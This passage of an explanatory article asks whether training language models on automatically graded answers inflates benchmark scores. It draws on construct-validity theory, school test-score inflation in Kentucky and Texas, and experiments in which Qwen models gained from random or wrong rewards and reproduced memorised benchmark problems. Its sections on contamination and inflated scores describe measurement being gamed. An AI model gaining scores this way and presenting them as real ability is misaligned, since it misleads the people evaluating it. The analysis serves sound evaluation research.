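# Does training on automatically graded tasks narrow what AI benchmarks measure?

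## Test validity and training on checkable answers

In language model research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and track a single model's progress, and they usually report the result as a measure of a broader ability, such as mathematical reasoning or coding. They also train models on similar tasks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the result of the check is the reward. So training and testing both favour problems with a short answer that a program can mark right or wrong.

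The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, has fifteen questions, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. Suppose that a model gets 6 of the 15 right. Its developer then trains it on many thousands of older competition problems, rewarding correct final answers, and it gets 12 on a new paper that was not leaked and was scored correctly. The model has become better at finding the numbers that competition problems ask for, and it is hard to see how it could improve so much without also reasoning better in some respects. But the higher score does not show whether it has improved at other parts of mathematical reasoning, such as writing a proof that someone else can follow, noticing a gap in an argument, or seeing that a question makes no sense as posed, because the contest gives no marks for them.

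Psychologists and educational testers have studied this kind of question since the 1950s under the name "construct validity". The construct is the skill or attribute that a tester wants to measure. Construct validity is how well evidence and theory support reading a test score as a measure of that construct.

### Four accounts of construct validity

The most direct way to check a test is to compare its scores with the outcome the tester cares about, which is called the criterion. A correlation between the two is criterion evidence. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. MedQA is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about short descriptions of patients. Its natural criterion is a model's accuracy in diagnosing real patients, which a hospital could calculate from its own records. If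 the models that do well on MedQA also diagnose well, the benchmark has criterion evidence.

Reasoning has no such criterion, or at least none that everyone accepts as complete. Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) addresses such cases. They imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Someone proposes that X measures proneness to anxiety, but it could just as easily measure academic ambition. The investigator then finds that X correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Agreement with other measures of the same construct is called convergent evidence, and a lack of correlation with measures of other constructs is called discriminant evidence. Here the discriminant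 evidence makes the ambition interpretation hard to defend.

The example relies on Cronbach and Meehl's view of constructs. They hold that a term like "anxiety" gets its meaning from a nomological network, which is the set of relations that a theory predicts between the construct, other constructs and observable things. Investigators validate a test by finding that its scores behave as the network predicts. Sometimes they can also set rough bounds on how much of the variation in scores reflects the construct. If creativity by definition excludes knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in its scores (0.40 squared) is something other than creativity. If the same test correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, then tentatively at least 36 per cent of the variation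 is creativity. Creativity's share would then be between 36 and 84 per cent, a range that further studies could narrow.

A developer who followed this advice would write down the network before writing the benchmark. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, sketches how to do this using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard map of human cognitive abilities. In that theory, reasoning covers narrower tasks such as continuing a number sequence, working through a syllogism or planning a search in several steps, and it correlates with other broad abilities, including working memory and processing speed. If a competition-maths score doubled while scores on syllogisms and planning stayed the same, it would be hard to defend calling the maths score a reasoning score. Freiesleben points out that filling in such a network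 should be easier for models than for people, because the same model can take any number of tests.

Cronbach and Meehl, following the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen, consider pupils whose test scores rise after coaching. If the coaching also improves the pupils' intellectual work in school, the rise supports the test's validity, because the score rose with the skill. If the coaching improves test-taking but not schoolwork, a test that responds to it is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. The same reasoning applies to training a model with reinforcement learning. The score rises in both cases, so distinguishing them requires evidence from outside the test.

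By the 1980s testers had several kinds of validity, and many used whichever was convenient. Messick (1987), in *Validity*, argued that there is only one kind, construct validity, and that every sort of evidence contributes to it. His shorter statement of this view, *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), treats validity as a judgement about what scores mean and how people may use them, not as a fixed property of the test. It names two threats to validity.

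In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out important parts of the construct. Alaa and colleagues mention a 1982 study which found that the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire, covered six of the nine diagnostic criteria for depression then in use, touched on two more, and missed agitation. The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores change for reasons unrelated to the construct. It can lower scores, as when pupils who know the history do badly on a history test because they read poorly. It can also raise them, as in Messick's example of a musician who takes a sight-reading test but has already practised the piece. The equivalent for a language model is contamination, where benchmark items or their solutions were in the training data.

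Irrelevant difficulty can distort comparisons of scores before and after training. Suppose a model can solve a problem but writes its answer in a form that the checking program fails to recognise. A little training on the expected format fixes this. The later score then measures the model's mathematical ability more accurately than the earlier one, but the increase overstates how much mathematics the model learned, because it could already solve the problem.

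What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick concedes that people will disagree about it. Skill in communicating mathematics is irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of "mathematical power", the broader aim that American mathematics teachers adopted in their 1989 standards. Similarly, whether the AIME leaves out something important depends on whether "mathematical reasoning" is defined to include the ability to write a proof.

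Messick sorts the evidence under six aspects, which carry over to benchmarks without much strain:

| Aspect | What the evidence should show | For a benchmark called "reasoning" |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The tasks are relevant and cover the important parts of the construct | Does it include proofs and plans, or only problems with short answers? |
| Substantive | Test-takers use the mental processes that the theory describes | Does the model derive the answer, recall it or guess it? |
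| Structural | The scoring rule fits the structure of the construct | Does one mark per final answer suit a skill with many steps? |
| Generalisability | Scores hold across tasks, occasions and graders | Does the score hold up on fresh problems and new wordings? |
| External | Scores relate to other measures as the theory predicts | Do high scorers also do well on other tests of reasoning? |
| Consequential | The effects of using the score, intended or not | What do developers neglect while they train for this score? |

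Messick holds that a bad effect of testing counts against a test's validity only when it comes from a defect in the test, a condition that some summaries understate. One such defect is leaving out part of the construct. If developers neglect proof-writing because the leading benchmarks ignore it, that would count against the validity of those benchmarks.

The six headings still leave a developer without a starting point. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) had complained that the usual advice to gather many kinds of evidence tempts people to gather whatever is easy. Kane proposes spelling out the interpretive argument, which is the chain of inferences from a score to a conclusion, and then testing its weakest link. Kane's example is a college that uses an algebra test to place students in either calculus or a remedial course. This use of the test assumes that calculus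 requires algebra, that the test measures the algebra calculus requires, that the pass mark is in the right place and, less obviously, that the remedial course works.

For the AIME model, the chain might start with its score of 12 out of 15 on this paper. The model would therefore do about as well on other papers of the same type, which Kane calls generalisation. It follows that the model reasons well about mathematics outside contests, which is extrapolation, and so a research group can rely on it. The extrapolation is probably safe enough for a seventeen-year-old contestant, since someone who learned mathematics in the ordinary way and solves twelve such problems can usually explain the solutions. But for a model whose developer rewarded final answers on thousands of similar problems, it is a new assumption that needs its own evidence. Alaa and colleagues make a similar point about medical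 licensing exams, which testers refined over decades by watching how people perform, with no guarantee that the exams work the same way for language models. Kane thought that assumptions do more damage than errors of logic, and that hidden assumptions do the most.

All this leaves open whether the construct exists. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) make that the main question in *The Concept of Validity*, arguing that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Borsboom's doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, gives the longer argument and strictly separates validity, a property of the test, from validation, the work of finding out whether the test has that property. Borsboom also criticizes the use of nomological networks to define attributes. Describing intelligence as whatever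 is associated with more general knowledge and less crime does not identify it, because too many other things fit the description.

To meet this standard, a developer would have to identify what "reasoning" refers to inside a model and show that differences in it cause differences in the score. Freiesleben doubts that anyone can do this yet. Interpretability research, which studies the internal mechanisms behind a model's behaviour, has found some mechanisms for narrow operations such as addition, but only fragments of the mechanisms for anything as broad as reasoning.

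The causal account is still useful here, partly because it requires little of a test. Borsboom treats validity as all or nothing, and how well a test measures as a separate technical matter, so a test of reasoning can be valid even if it also responds to several other things. Someone could therefore grant that the AIME is a valid test of reasoning and still ask what caused a particular rise from 6 to 12. Borsboom also allows that a test may measure differences between people without describing changes within any one person. Similarly, AIME scores might rank twenty models correctly by reasoning ability, even if the rise in one model's score during training had another cause.

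Freiesleben recommends the network account for language models, arguing that it avoids claims about what exists inside them and specifies the construct in more detail than Messick or Kane do. The account seems right for deciding what a benchmark called "reasoning" should contain. It has a weakness when applied to a newly trained model, which Freiesleben partly concedes. The relations in the network come from studies of people, and reasoning may relate differently to a model's other abilities. People who become excellent at contest problems seldom remain very bad at explaining them. A correlation that holds among people for that reason may fail when training improves only one of the two abilities.

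### How a checked answer becomes a training signal

Whether training pushes on only one side depends on what it rewards. Several algorithms can use checked answers to update a model, including the widely used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024.

The developer gives the model a problem and samples a group of responses, say eight. Each response consists of a stretch of working, often thousands of words long, and a final answer. A verifier, the program that decides whether an answer counts as correct, compares the final answer with the stored one and returns 1 or 0. The algorithm then works out how much better or worse each response did than the rest of its group:

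advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight responses are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each right response gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The update then adjusts the model's parameters to make every token (a word or piece of a word) in the two right responses more probable, with a weight of 1.73, and every token in the six wrong ones less probable, with a weight of 0.58. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go, and the original version of the algorithm adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

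Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare successes count for more. If only one response in eight is right, its advantage is about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. The signal therefore comes from problems that the model solves some of the time, and tasks for which nobody can write a verifier provide none.

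The reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose one of the two correct responses derives the number properly, while the other makes two mistakes that cancel out. The algorithm assigns +1.73 to every token in both, including the mistakes. If a third response reasons correctly for two pages but gets the last addition wrong, every token in it gets −0.58.

Over many problems, sound methods reach the right number more often than unsound ones, and a blind guess among a thousand possible answers is almost always wrong. This is the best reason to expect that training on final answers improves reasoning itself, and it is a good one. But such training discourages unsound work only when it changes the answer. A model loses no reward if it skips a case that doesn't affect the total, relies on an unproved lemma that happens to be true, or writes an explanation that nobody can follow.

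Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching how people arrive at their answers, because a score can depend on something other than the skill being tested. If pupils fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their low scores don't show that they are weak at mathematics. When a model has been trained on final answers, a high score may not show that it is good at mathematics, and checking this requires reading the model's working.

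Some developers instead use a reward model, which is trained on human preferences and scores a whole response without a reference answer. Its scores can reflect clarity and completeness, though they have errors of their own. Training with a verifier acts directly on the part of a skill whose results a program can grade. Any improvement in the rest of the skill comes through transfer, a gain on kinds of tasks that the training did not include.

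### Three meanings of "narrowing"

The claim that training on automatically graded tasks narrows what benchmarks measure could mean any of three things. Each requires different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false.

One claim is that the test was narrow to begin with, a problem called construct underrepresentation, which would exist even if nobody had ever trained a model on checkable answers. Plenty of evidence supports this claim. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. Exact matching, which gives credit only when the response equals the stored answer, was used in scoring 81.3 per cent of them and was the only metric in 40.7 per cent. Human ratings were used in 13.0 per cent. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4 per cent of the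 articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, shows how far a benchmark's score can be from the ability it is meant to measure. In Bean and colleagues' terms, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to a word problem, and the metric is an exact match. They also point out that AIME contestants work without calculators, so the setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, and a high score gives little evidence of how well a model handles awkward numbers.

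The articles in the review come from conferences held between 2018 and 2024, mostly before RLVR became a standard part of training. Benchmark designers had chosen exact matching for reasons unrelated to RLVR. A narrow test is also not necessarily misleading. Cronbach and Meehl mention a multiple-choice spelling test used in place of dictation, which works as long as the people who do well on one also do well on the other.

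Another claim is that training breaks this link by raising the checkable part of the skill more than the rest, so the score no longer tracks the whole skill. The result is score inflation, a gain on the test larger than the gain in the construct. In a hypothetical case, 60 per cent of a skill is checkable, the benchmark tests only that part, and both the checkable and uncheckable parts start at 50 out of 100. Training raises the checkable part to 80 and, through transfer, raises the other to 56.

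benchmark gain = 80 − 50 = 30

gain in the skill = 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 6 = 18 + 2.4 = 20.4

The benchmark overstates the improvement by 9.6 points, close to a third of its 30-point rise. This is the uncheckable share of the skill multiplied by the difference between the two gains, 0.4 × (30 − 6). There is therefore no inflation if the two parts rise by the same amount, however narrow the test, or if the whole skill is checkable. Inflation can also accompany real progress. In this example the skill improved a good deal, and even the neglected part improved somewhat. For the skill as a whole to stand still while the benchmark rose by 30 points, the uncheckable part would have to fall by 45 points, from 50 to 5.

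The weights and the decision to add the parts together are both matters of judgement. Messick raises the question of how to combine parts as the structural aspect of validity, and criticises Kane's placement example for passing over it. A total score lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others, which may be the wrong model of readiness for calculus. Similarly, if someone needs a result that is both correct and properly justified, a better answer may not make up for a weak argument. If the skill is instead scored by its weaker part, it goes from 50 to 56, a gain of 6 against the benchmark's 30. How severe inflation looks can therefore depend on how the parts are combined as much as on what happened in training.

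Researchers cannot detect inflation from the benchmark score alone, because the score is 80 whether the uncheckable part is at 80 or at 44. They need to measure the uncheckable part before and after training, or use an audit test, which is a second test that measures the same construct but that the training did not aim at.

The remaining claim is that "reasoning" may come to mean whatever exactly matched scores measure, as researchers keep reporting such scores under that heading. In the worked example, this change of definition would raise the checkable share of the skill from 60 to 100 per cent. The gain in the skill would then be the full 30 points, with no inflation, although the model would be the same. Existing definitions leave room for such a change. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2 per cent of the articles define what they set out to measure, and that nearly half of those definitions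 are contested. Evidence for the change would have to come from tracking which results researchers accept over time as showing that a model reasons, and which they stop asking for.

A redefinition of this sort can be an improvement. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature, which originally meant how hot things felt. When mercury thermometer readings differed from what people felt by touch, people eventually came to trust the thermometers for three reasons: observers agreed on the readings, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading each time, and a theory of molecular motion eventually explained why mercury expands. Exact matching already provides agreement between observers, because a verifier gives the same mark every time. It is an open question whether it also reveals similar regularities or whether a theory can explain the scores. Cronbach and Meehl treat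 any change to the network that defines a construct as, in effect, creating a new construct, and they ask for fresh data before anyone relies on it. For "reasoning" in the narrower sense, those data would have to show that final-answer scores predict how models perform on other work at least as well as the expert judgement they replace.

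## School tests under pressure: Kentucky and the audit test

Score inflation was a problem in American schools long before anyone trained a language model, and the best-documented case comes from Kentucky. In 1989 the state's supreme court threw out the school system. *Achieving Equity and Excellence* (1995), a law review article, explains that the 1990 reform act relied on a new test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), to turn the court's broad goals into specific targets for schools. FairTest, a group that campaigns on testing, reports in *Kentucky's Assessment Program* that schools earned cash for raising their scores and that the state could take over a school whose scores fell or kept failing to rise. Scores rose in every subject, according to White (1997) in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*, and a state spokeswoman was "real happy with the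 gains over the last five years".

In 1951, E. F. Lindquist, one of the founders of standardised testing, expected that the wide use of a test would weaken its correlation with what it was meant to measure, because rewards for high scores would make the tested behaviour the real aim of teaching (quoted in Koretz, 2015, *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*). The psychologist Donald Campbell later generalised the point in what is now called Campbell's law: the more people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more they distort both the statistic and the work it is meant to monitor. Researchers can't tell from the law how large the distortion will be, so they need a second measurement to find out.

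Kentucky's audit test was the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils in each state. It produces no results for individual schools, so teachers had no reason to coach for it. The legislature had also required KIRIS to reflect NAEP's content frameworks. If Kentucky's children had learned as much as their KIRIS scores implied, most of the improvement should have appeared on NAEP too. In *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), a study for the research organisation RAND, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron found that after three years the mathematics gains on KIRIS were roughly four times those on NAEP, in both fourth and eighth grade.

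The reading result was more extreme. Fourth-grade scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years on KIRIS and not at all on NAEP. For mathematics, *Exploring Data and Methods to Assess and Understand the Performance of SSI* (Lee, McIntire and Coladarci, 2004) gives the percentage of pupils rated proficient on each test. In fourth grade, this rose from 5 to 14 per cent on KIRIS and from 13 to 16 per cent on NAEP. If scores follow a bell curve with a constant spread, a rise from 5 to 14 per cent means the proficiency threshold went from 1.64 standard deviations above the average to 1.08, so the average rose by 0.56. The other mathematics figures below are calculated the same way.

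| Subject and grade | Years | KIRIS gain (standard deviations) | NAEP gain (standard deviations) | KIRIS gain ÷ NAEP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, grade 4 | 1992–94 | about 0.75 | about 0 | undefined |
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 1992–96 | 0.56 | 0.13 | about 4 |
| Mathematics, grade 8 | 1992–96 | 0.54 | 0.09 | about 6 |

Lee and colleagues use a different conversion, Cohen's h, which gives smaller gains (0.32 against 0.08, and 0.38 against 0.06) but similar ratios. The eighth-grade ratio is uncertain under either conversion because it depends on a NAEP rise from 14 to 16 per cent, and the rounding of those percentages alone could put it anywhere from about 4 to more than 12. Neither NAEP rise in mathematics was statistically significant. The inverse ratio, which is the share of the state-test gain that appeared on NAEP, stays finite when the NAEP gain is close to zero. Under a quarter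 of the fourth-grade mathematics gain appeared on NAEP, about a sixth of the eighth-grade mathematics gain, and none of the reading gain.

KIRIS consisted mostly of questions that pupils answered in their own words and other performance tasks, rather than multiple-choice questions. Its scores evidently became inflated despite this open-ended format.

### Teaching more, reallocating and coaching

*Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) classifies the ways teachers can raise scores by their likely effect on the validity of the gains. Teachers can spend more hours on a subject, work harder or find better methods, all of which raise students' skill and therefore their scores. They can also cheat, which raises only the scores. The difficult cases are reallocation and coaching, which NCME's *Educational Measurement* (2026), a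 standard handbook of the testing profession, lists among the unintended effects of holding schools accountable for their scores.

Reallocation means moving effort towards the content that a test covers. Koretz gives an example from New York, whose eighth-grade standards included working out the angles around parallel lines and understanding that numerical information can take arithmetic, algebraic or graphical form. Over four years, the state tested the first standard six times and never tested the second. A teacher who noticed this could drop the untested topic and spend that time on angles. The pupils would know more about angles, but their total score would overstate how much mathematics they knew. Reallocation can still raise the skill as a whole if the tested topics matter more than the ones they displace. Taking time from history to teach mathematics does not inflate the mathematics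 score, though pupils may learn less history.

Coaching exploits incidental features of the questions. New York's seventh-grade tests asked pupils to compare numbers in scientific notation, and four of five such questions over four years listed four numbers and asked for the largest. A pupil can get these right without knowing what an exponent is, by picking the number with the largest exponent and, if two are tied, the one with the larger number in front. Koretz allows that a little coaching is useful when a format is so unfamiliar that pupils can't show what they know. The same argument supports teaching a model how to present its answer. In other cases, coaching tends to raise scores without improving the skill, or to waste time.

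Kentucky teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) described both broad changes in their teaching and focused test preparation. They attributed the first score gains much more to preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

### Measuring inflation with a second test

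Koretz treats a test as a bundle of performance elements. Each element has a test weight, which is how much it affects the score, and an inference weight, which is how much it matters to the conclusion that people draw from the score. If each set of weights adds up to 1, and the total is a weighted sum, it follows that:

inflation = sum over elements of (test weight − inference weight) × gain on the element

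Reallocation produces large gains on elements that the test weights too heavily, while coaching produces gains on elements with zero inference weight, such as question format. For the earlier hypothetical skill, in which the checkable 60 per cent gained 30 points and the rest gained 6, the formula again gives 9.6 points of inflation.

Nobody observes all these elements separately, so an audit test samples them again, with weights close to the inference weights and without the target test's incidental features. Subtracting the audit test's gain from the target test's gain estimates the inflation, and dividing the audit gain by the target gain estimates the fraction of the improvement that is real.

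The estimate depends on choosing a suitable audit test. If the audit gave the checkable part a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.6, its gain would be 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 6 = 25.2 points. That is only 4.8 points below the target test's gain, so the audit would detect only half the inflation. NAEP may have understated inflation in Kentucky in this way, since it was built on frameworks similar to those of KIRIS and some preparation for KIRIS probably helped pupils on it too. An audit that gives too little weight to what pupils learned makes real progress look like inflation.

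In an earlier study, *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) used a test that a school district had abandoned to study its third-graders. The district was large, poor and urban, and the researchers agreed not to name it. In 1987 it had replaced one commercial multiple-choice test, "Test C", with another, "Test B". The district reported results as grade equivalents, on which 3.7 was the national midpoint for third-graders in spring and each 0.1 stood for a month of school. The median school's mathematics score was 4.25 in the last year of Test C, dropped to 3.7 on Test B, and had recovered to about 4.3 by 1990.

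The researchers then gave Test C again, to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.83, about four months below its 1986 level. Adjusted for more recent national norms, the score was 3.7, six months below the result on Test B in the same year. The 1986 score probably included several months' worth of familiarity with Test C, which teachers no longer had a reason to keep up, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that children had become worse at arithmetic.

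Reading results were less consistent. The median school again fell by about four months on Test C, while in 1990 it did about as well on that test as on Test B. But reading scores on Test B had hardly risen since 1987, so there was little gain that could have been inflated.

In Texas, a later case, score inflation occurred alongside substantial real progress. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, found that fourth-grade reading rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test between 1994 and 1998, depending on pupils' ethnic group, and by 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. Fourth-grade mathematics rose by 0.25 to 0.43 on NAEP over a slightly earlier period, well above the national trend, but the gains on the state test were larger still.

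Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 pupils in 20 Texas schools. Pupils' state mathematics scores correlated 0.81 with their state reading scores but only 0.46 with their scores on a different mathematics test. Cronbach and Meehl would have expected the two mathematics tests to agree more closely than the state mathematics and reading tests did. The schools' average scores on the two mathematics tests had a correlation of 0.02. The schools were not a representative sample, but the result suggests that a test can rank individual pupils fairly well and still be useless for comparing their schools.

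### Objections to the audit

A gain on KIRIS alone could have been real if Kentucky had deliberately taught some kind of mathematics that NAEP neglected. This is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference, because the two tests shared frameworks. A difference in what the tests measure is even less likely to explain the 1991 study's results, because the district had accepted Test C as its own measure of mathematics four years earlier.

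Changes in the target test are a more serious worry. KIRIS dropped its multiple-choice questions during the period, and the state linked each year's scale only to the previous year's, so errors could accumulate. Lee and colleagues found a similar divergence in Maine, where schools had less at stake. Fourth-grade mathematics scores there rose by 0.39 standard deviations on the state test and 0.03 on NAEP, a ratio of 13, while the eighth-grade ratio was only 2. Three-quarters of the fourth-grade rise came in a single year, just after Maine had changed the test's format. That jump looks more like a fault in the scale than a sudden success in coaching. Some of Kentucky's gain may have the same cause, though the teachers' account also points to test preparation.

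Pupils may also try less hard on a test that doesn't count. Klein and colleagues answer that low effort doesn't affect the gain if it lowers scores equally every year. The 1991 study checked motivation more directly. It gave 136 pupils a parallel form of Test B in mathematics, which had different questions in the same style and no consequences. Their median score was at the 78th percentile on both versions. A lack of effort would have lowered the second score, although practice from the first sitting could have hidden a small effect.

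*Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that the case for blaming high stakes rests on little evidence, including this one study of an unidentified district with unidentified tests. The criticism is fair as far as causes go, because the researchers randomly assigned schools to different tests but did not randomly assign the stakes. The experiment shows that scores failed to carry over, but it doesn't prove why.

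Kentucky was also an unusually bad case. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) estimates from state results for 2009 to 2024 that state tests overstate two-year gains on NAEP by about 0.05 standard deviations on average. It also finds that two-year NAEP trends have a reliability of 0.49, so about half of the variation between them is error. A single disagreement between a target test and an audit test is therefore weak evidence unless it is large.

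### From pupils to models

Koretz argues that this kind of inflation requires a predictable test, teachers who notice the pattern and some way to exploit it. Competition mathematics is predictable enough, because its problem types recur and its answers are short. In reinforcement learning, nobody has to notice the pattern, because each update makes whatever appeared in the rewarded responses more likely, including habits that work only on contest problems. Choosing training problems because a verifier can grade them resembles reallocation, and learning that a contest answer is usually a manageable whole number resembles coaching.

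A new AIME paper is the equivalent of the parallel form in the 1991 study. A model that does well on its unseen questions has not simply memorised the old ones, which rules out contamination, but its score may still be inflated. The district's pupils also did well on unseen questions in the familiar style, and their mathematics scores were still about half a year too high.

Models get far more practice than students do. A developer who samples eight responses to each of 20,000 problems, and goes through the set ten times, grades 1.6 million attempts. That is enough for a model to pick up patterns that no teacher would spot, but it may also be enough to learn a great deal of mathematics. Kentucky's ratios therefore can't be used to estimate how much of a model's gain is real.

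Schools also have a fixed number of hours, so more time on tested topics usually means less on others. But an AI developer can add training on checkable problems without removing any other training. The parts of the skill that those problems don't cover may then stay the same, improve through transfer, or get worse because the added training changes parameters they also depend on.

Audits are in some ways easier to run on models. A developer can give the base model and the trained model the same two tests, with the same number of attempts and the same limit on the length of the working, whereas Kentucky had to compare different children in different years. But it is harder to keep developers from training for the audit test. NAEP gave Kentucky's schools no individual scores to improve. Developers can see their own results on a public benchmark, and they have a strong reason to train for it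 once customers start comparing those results. Anyone who uses such a benchmark as an audit therefore needs to know what the developer trained on.

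## What a higher score on MATH or AIME consists of

In an audit test, researchers keep the training fixed and change the test. With an open model, they can also keep the benchmark fixed and train copies of the model with different rewards. If a copy trained with useless rewards gains nearly as much as one trained with correct answers, most of the gain comes from something other than learning from those answers.

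Much of this work uses Qwen2.5, a family of models that Alibaba released for download in 2024. The usual benchmark is MATH-500, which has 500 problems from MATH, a collection of secondary-school competition problems with short answers.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, on one collection of problems and varied the rule for giving a reward. Before this training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500.

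| Rule | Responses that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those that matched the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that matched the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Those that matched a common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | About half, chosen by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Any that put an answer in a box | 13.8 |

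Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, yet they produced 74 per cent of the gain that rewards for correct answers did. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points, two-thirds of the 15.3-point gain from rewarding correct answers.

The result did not hold for two other model families, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. Random and wrong rewards almost always left their scores flat or lowered them, and the OLMo models improved substantially only with rewards for correct answers. This is what one would expect if these models were learning from the information in the reward.

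Qwen gained 29.1 points from training on correct answers and 21.4 from training on random rewards. The two kinds of training changed the model in different ways, so the 7.7-point difference doesn't measure how much mathematics the correct answers taught it. Before either kind of training, 65 per cent of its solutions contained Python code. It couldn't run the code, so it wrote what it expected the code to print. It got 60.9 per cent of these solutions right, against 28.0 per cent of those in words alone. Random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6 per cent. On average across the reward rules, 58.3 per cent of the model's gain came from problems on which it switched from words to code.

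Shao and colleagues tested whether the code caused the improvement. When they made every solution begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the untrained model's score rose from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent, but the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. The format reward stopped helping when they changed it so that solutions containing Python earned nothing. Code does not fully explain the improvement, because the wrong-answer reward raised MATH-500 scores just as much with Python excluded. Many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so rewarding them may often have rewarded sound reasoning.

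Rewards for correct answers also kept working without Python. When the model was allowed to use Python, the share of solutions with code first rose and then fell as the model became more accurate at solving problems in words. This is the best sign in the experiment that correct answers taught the model something that random rewards did not.

Random rewards can strengthen a habit because of GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability. GRPO compares each response with the rest of its group, so without clipping the pushes up and down should cancel out. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Reasoning or Memorization?* with a limit of 20 per cent of the starting probability in either direction. When random updates carry a token's probability below the lower limit, clipping pushes it back up on average, and when they carry it above the upper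 limit, clipping pushes it back down. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the two pushes balance. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push occurs.

Clipping therefore makes a model do more of what it already does with confidence. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, though scores in single runs still rose or fell by chance. The June 2025 version of their paper left the exact mechanism open. In February 2026 they revised it to give clipping as the explanation, and wrote that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are.

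The starting score of 49.4 per cent was also too low. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same group reports that a prompt of irrelevant placeholder text raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as training with random rewards did. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard markup around a user's message, made its base models much worse at MATH-500, an example of what Messick called irrelevant difficulty. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the score it could already reach without the template. Understated starting scores seem to be common. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported lower base-model scores than the official ones.

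Answer format can also inflate a gain, since many scoring programs look for the answer only inside a box. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured this by rescoring stored responses with a second program that also reads answers stated in the text. The effect was close to zero on MATH-500 and GSM8K, because Qwen and the other base models in the study already boxed nearly all the answers that the second program could read. On multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, four 7-billion-parameter models gained an average of 22.5 points under the box-only program but only 4.0 under the second. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained by another method, nearly all of the gain remained.

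This fault therefore matters more for claims about transfer than for competition scores, although the evidence on mathematics is mixed. Lyu mentions a 2026 study by Chang and colleagues. In their own training runs, they found that most of the gain under a strict scorer came from answers that a lenient scorer would have accepted even before training.

### Problems the model had already seen

Some of Qwen's gain may also have come from memory. Wu and colleagues tested for contamination by giving a model only the beginning of a problem and asking it to continue. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then solved it correctly. Llama3.1-8B produced a different question.

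The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60 per cent of it. AMC stands for the American Mathematics Competitions, and LiveMathBench is a benchmark that its makers update with new problems.

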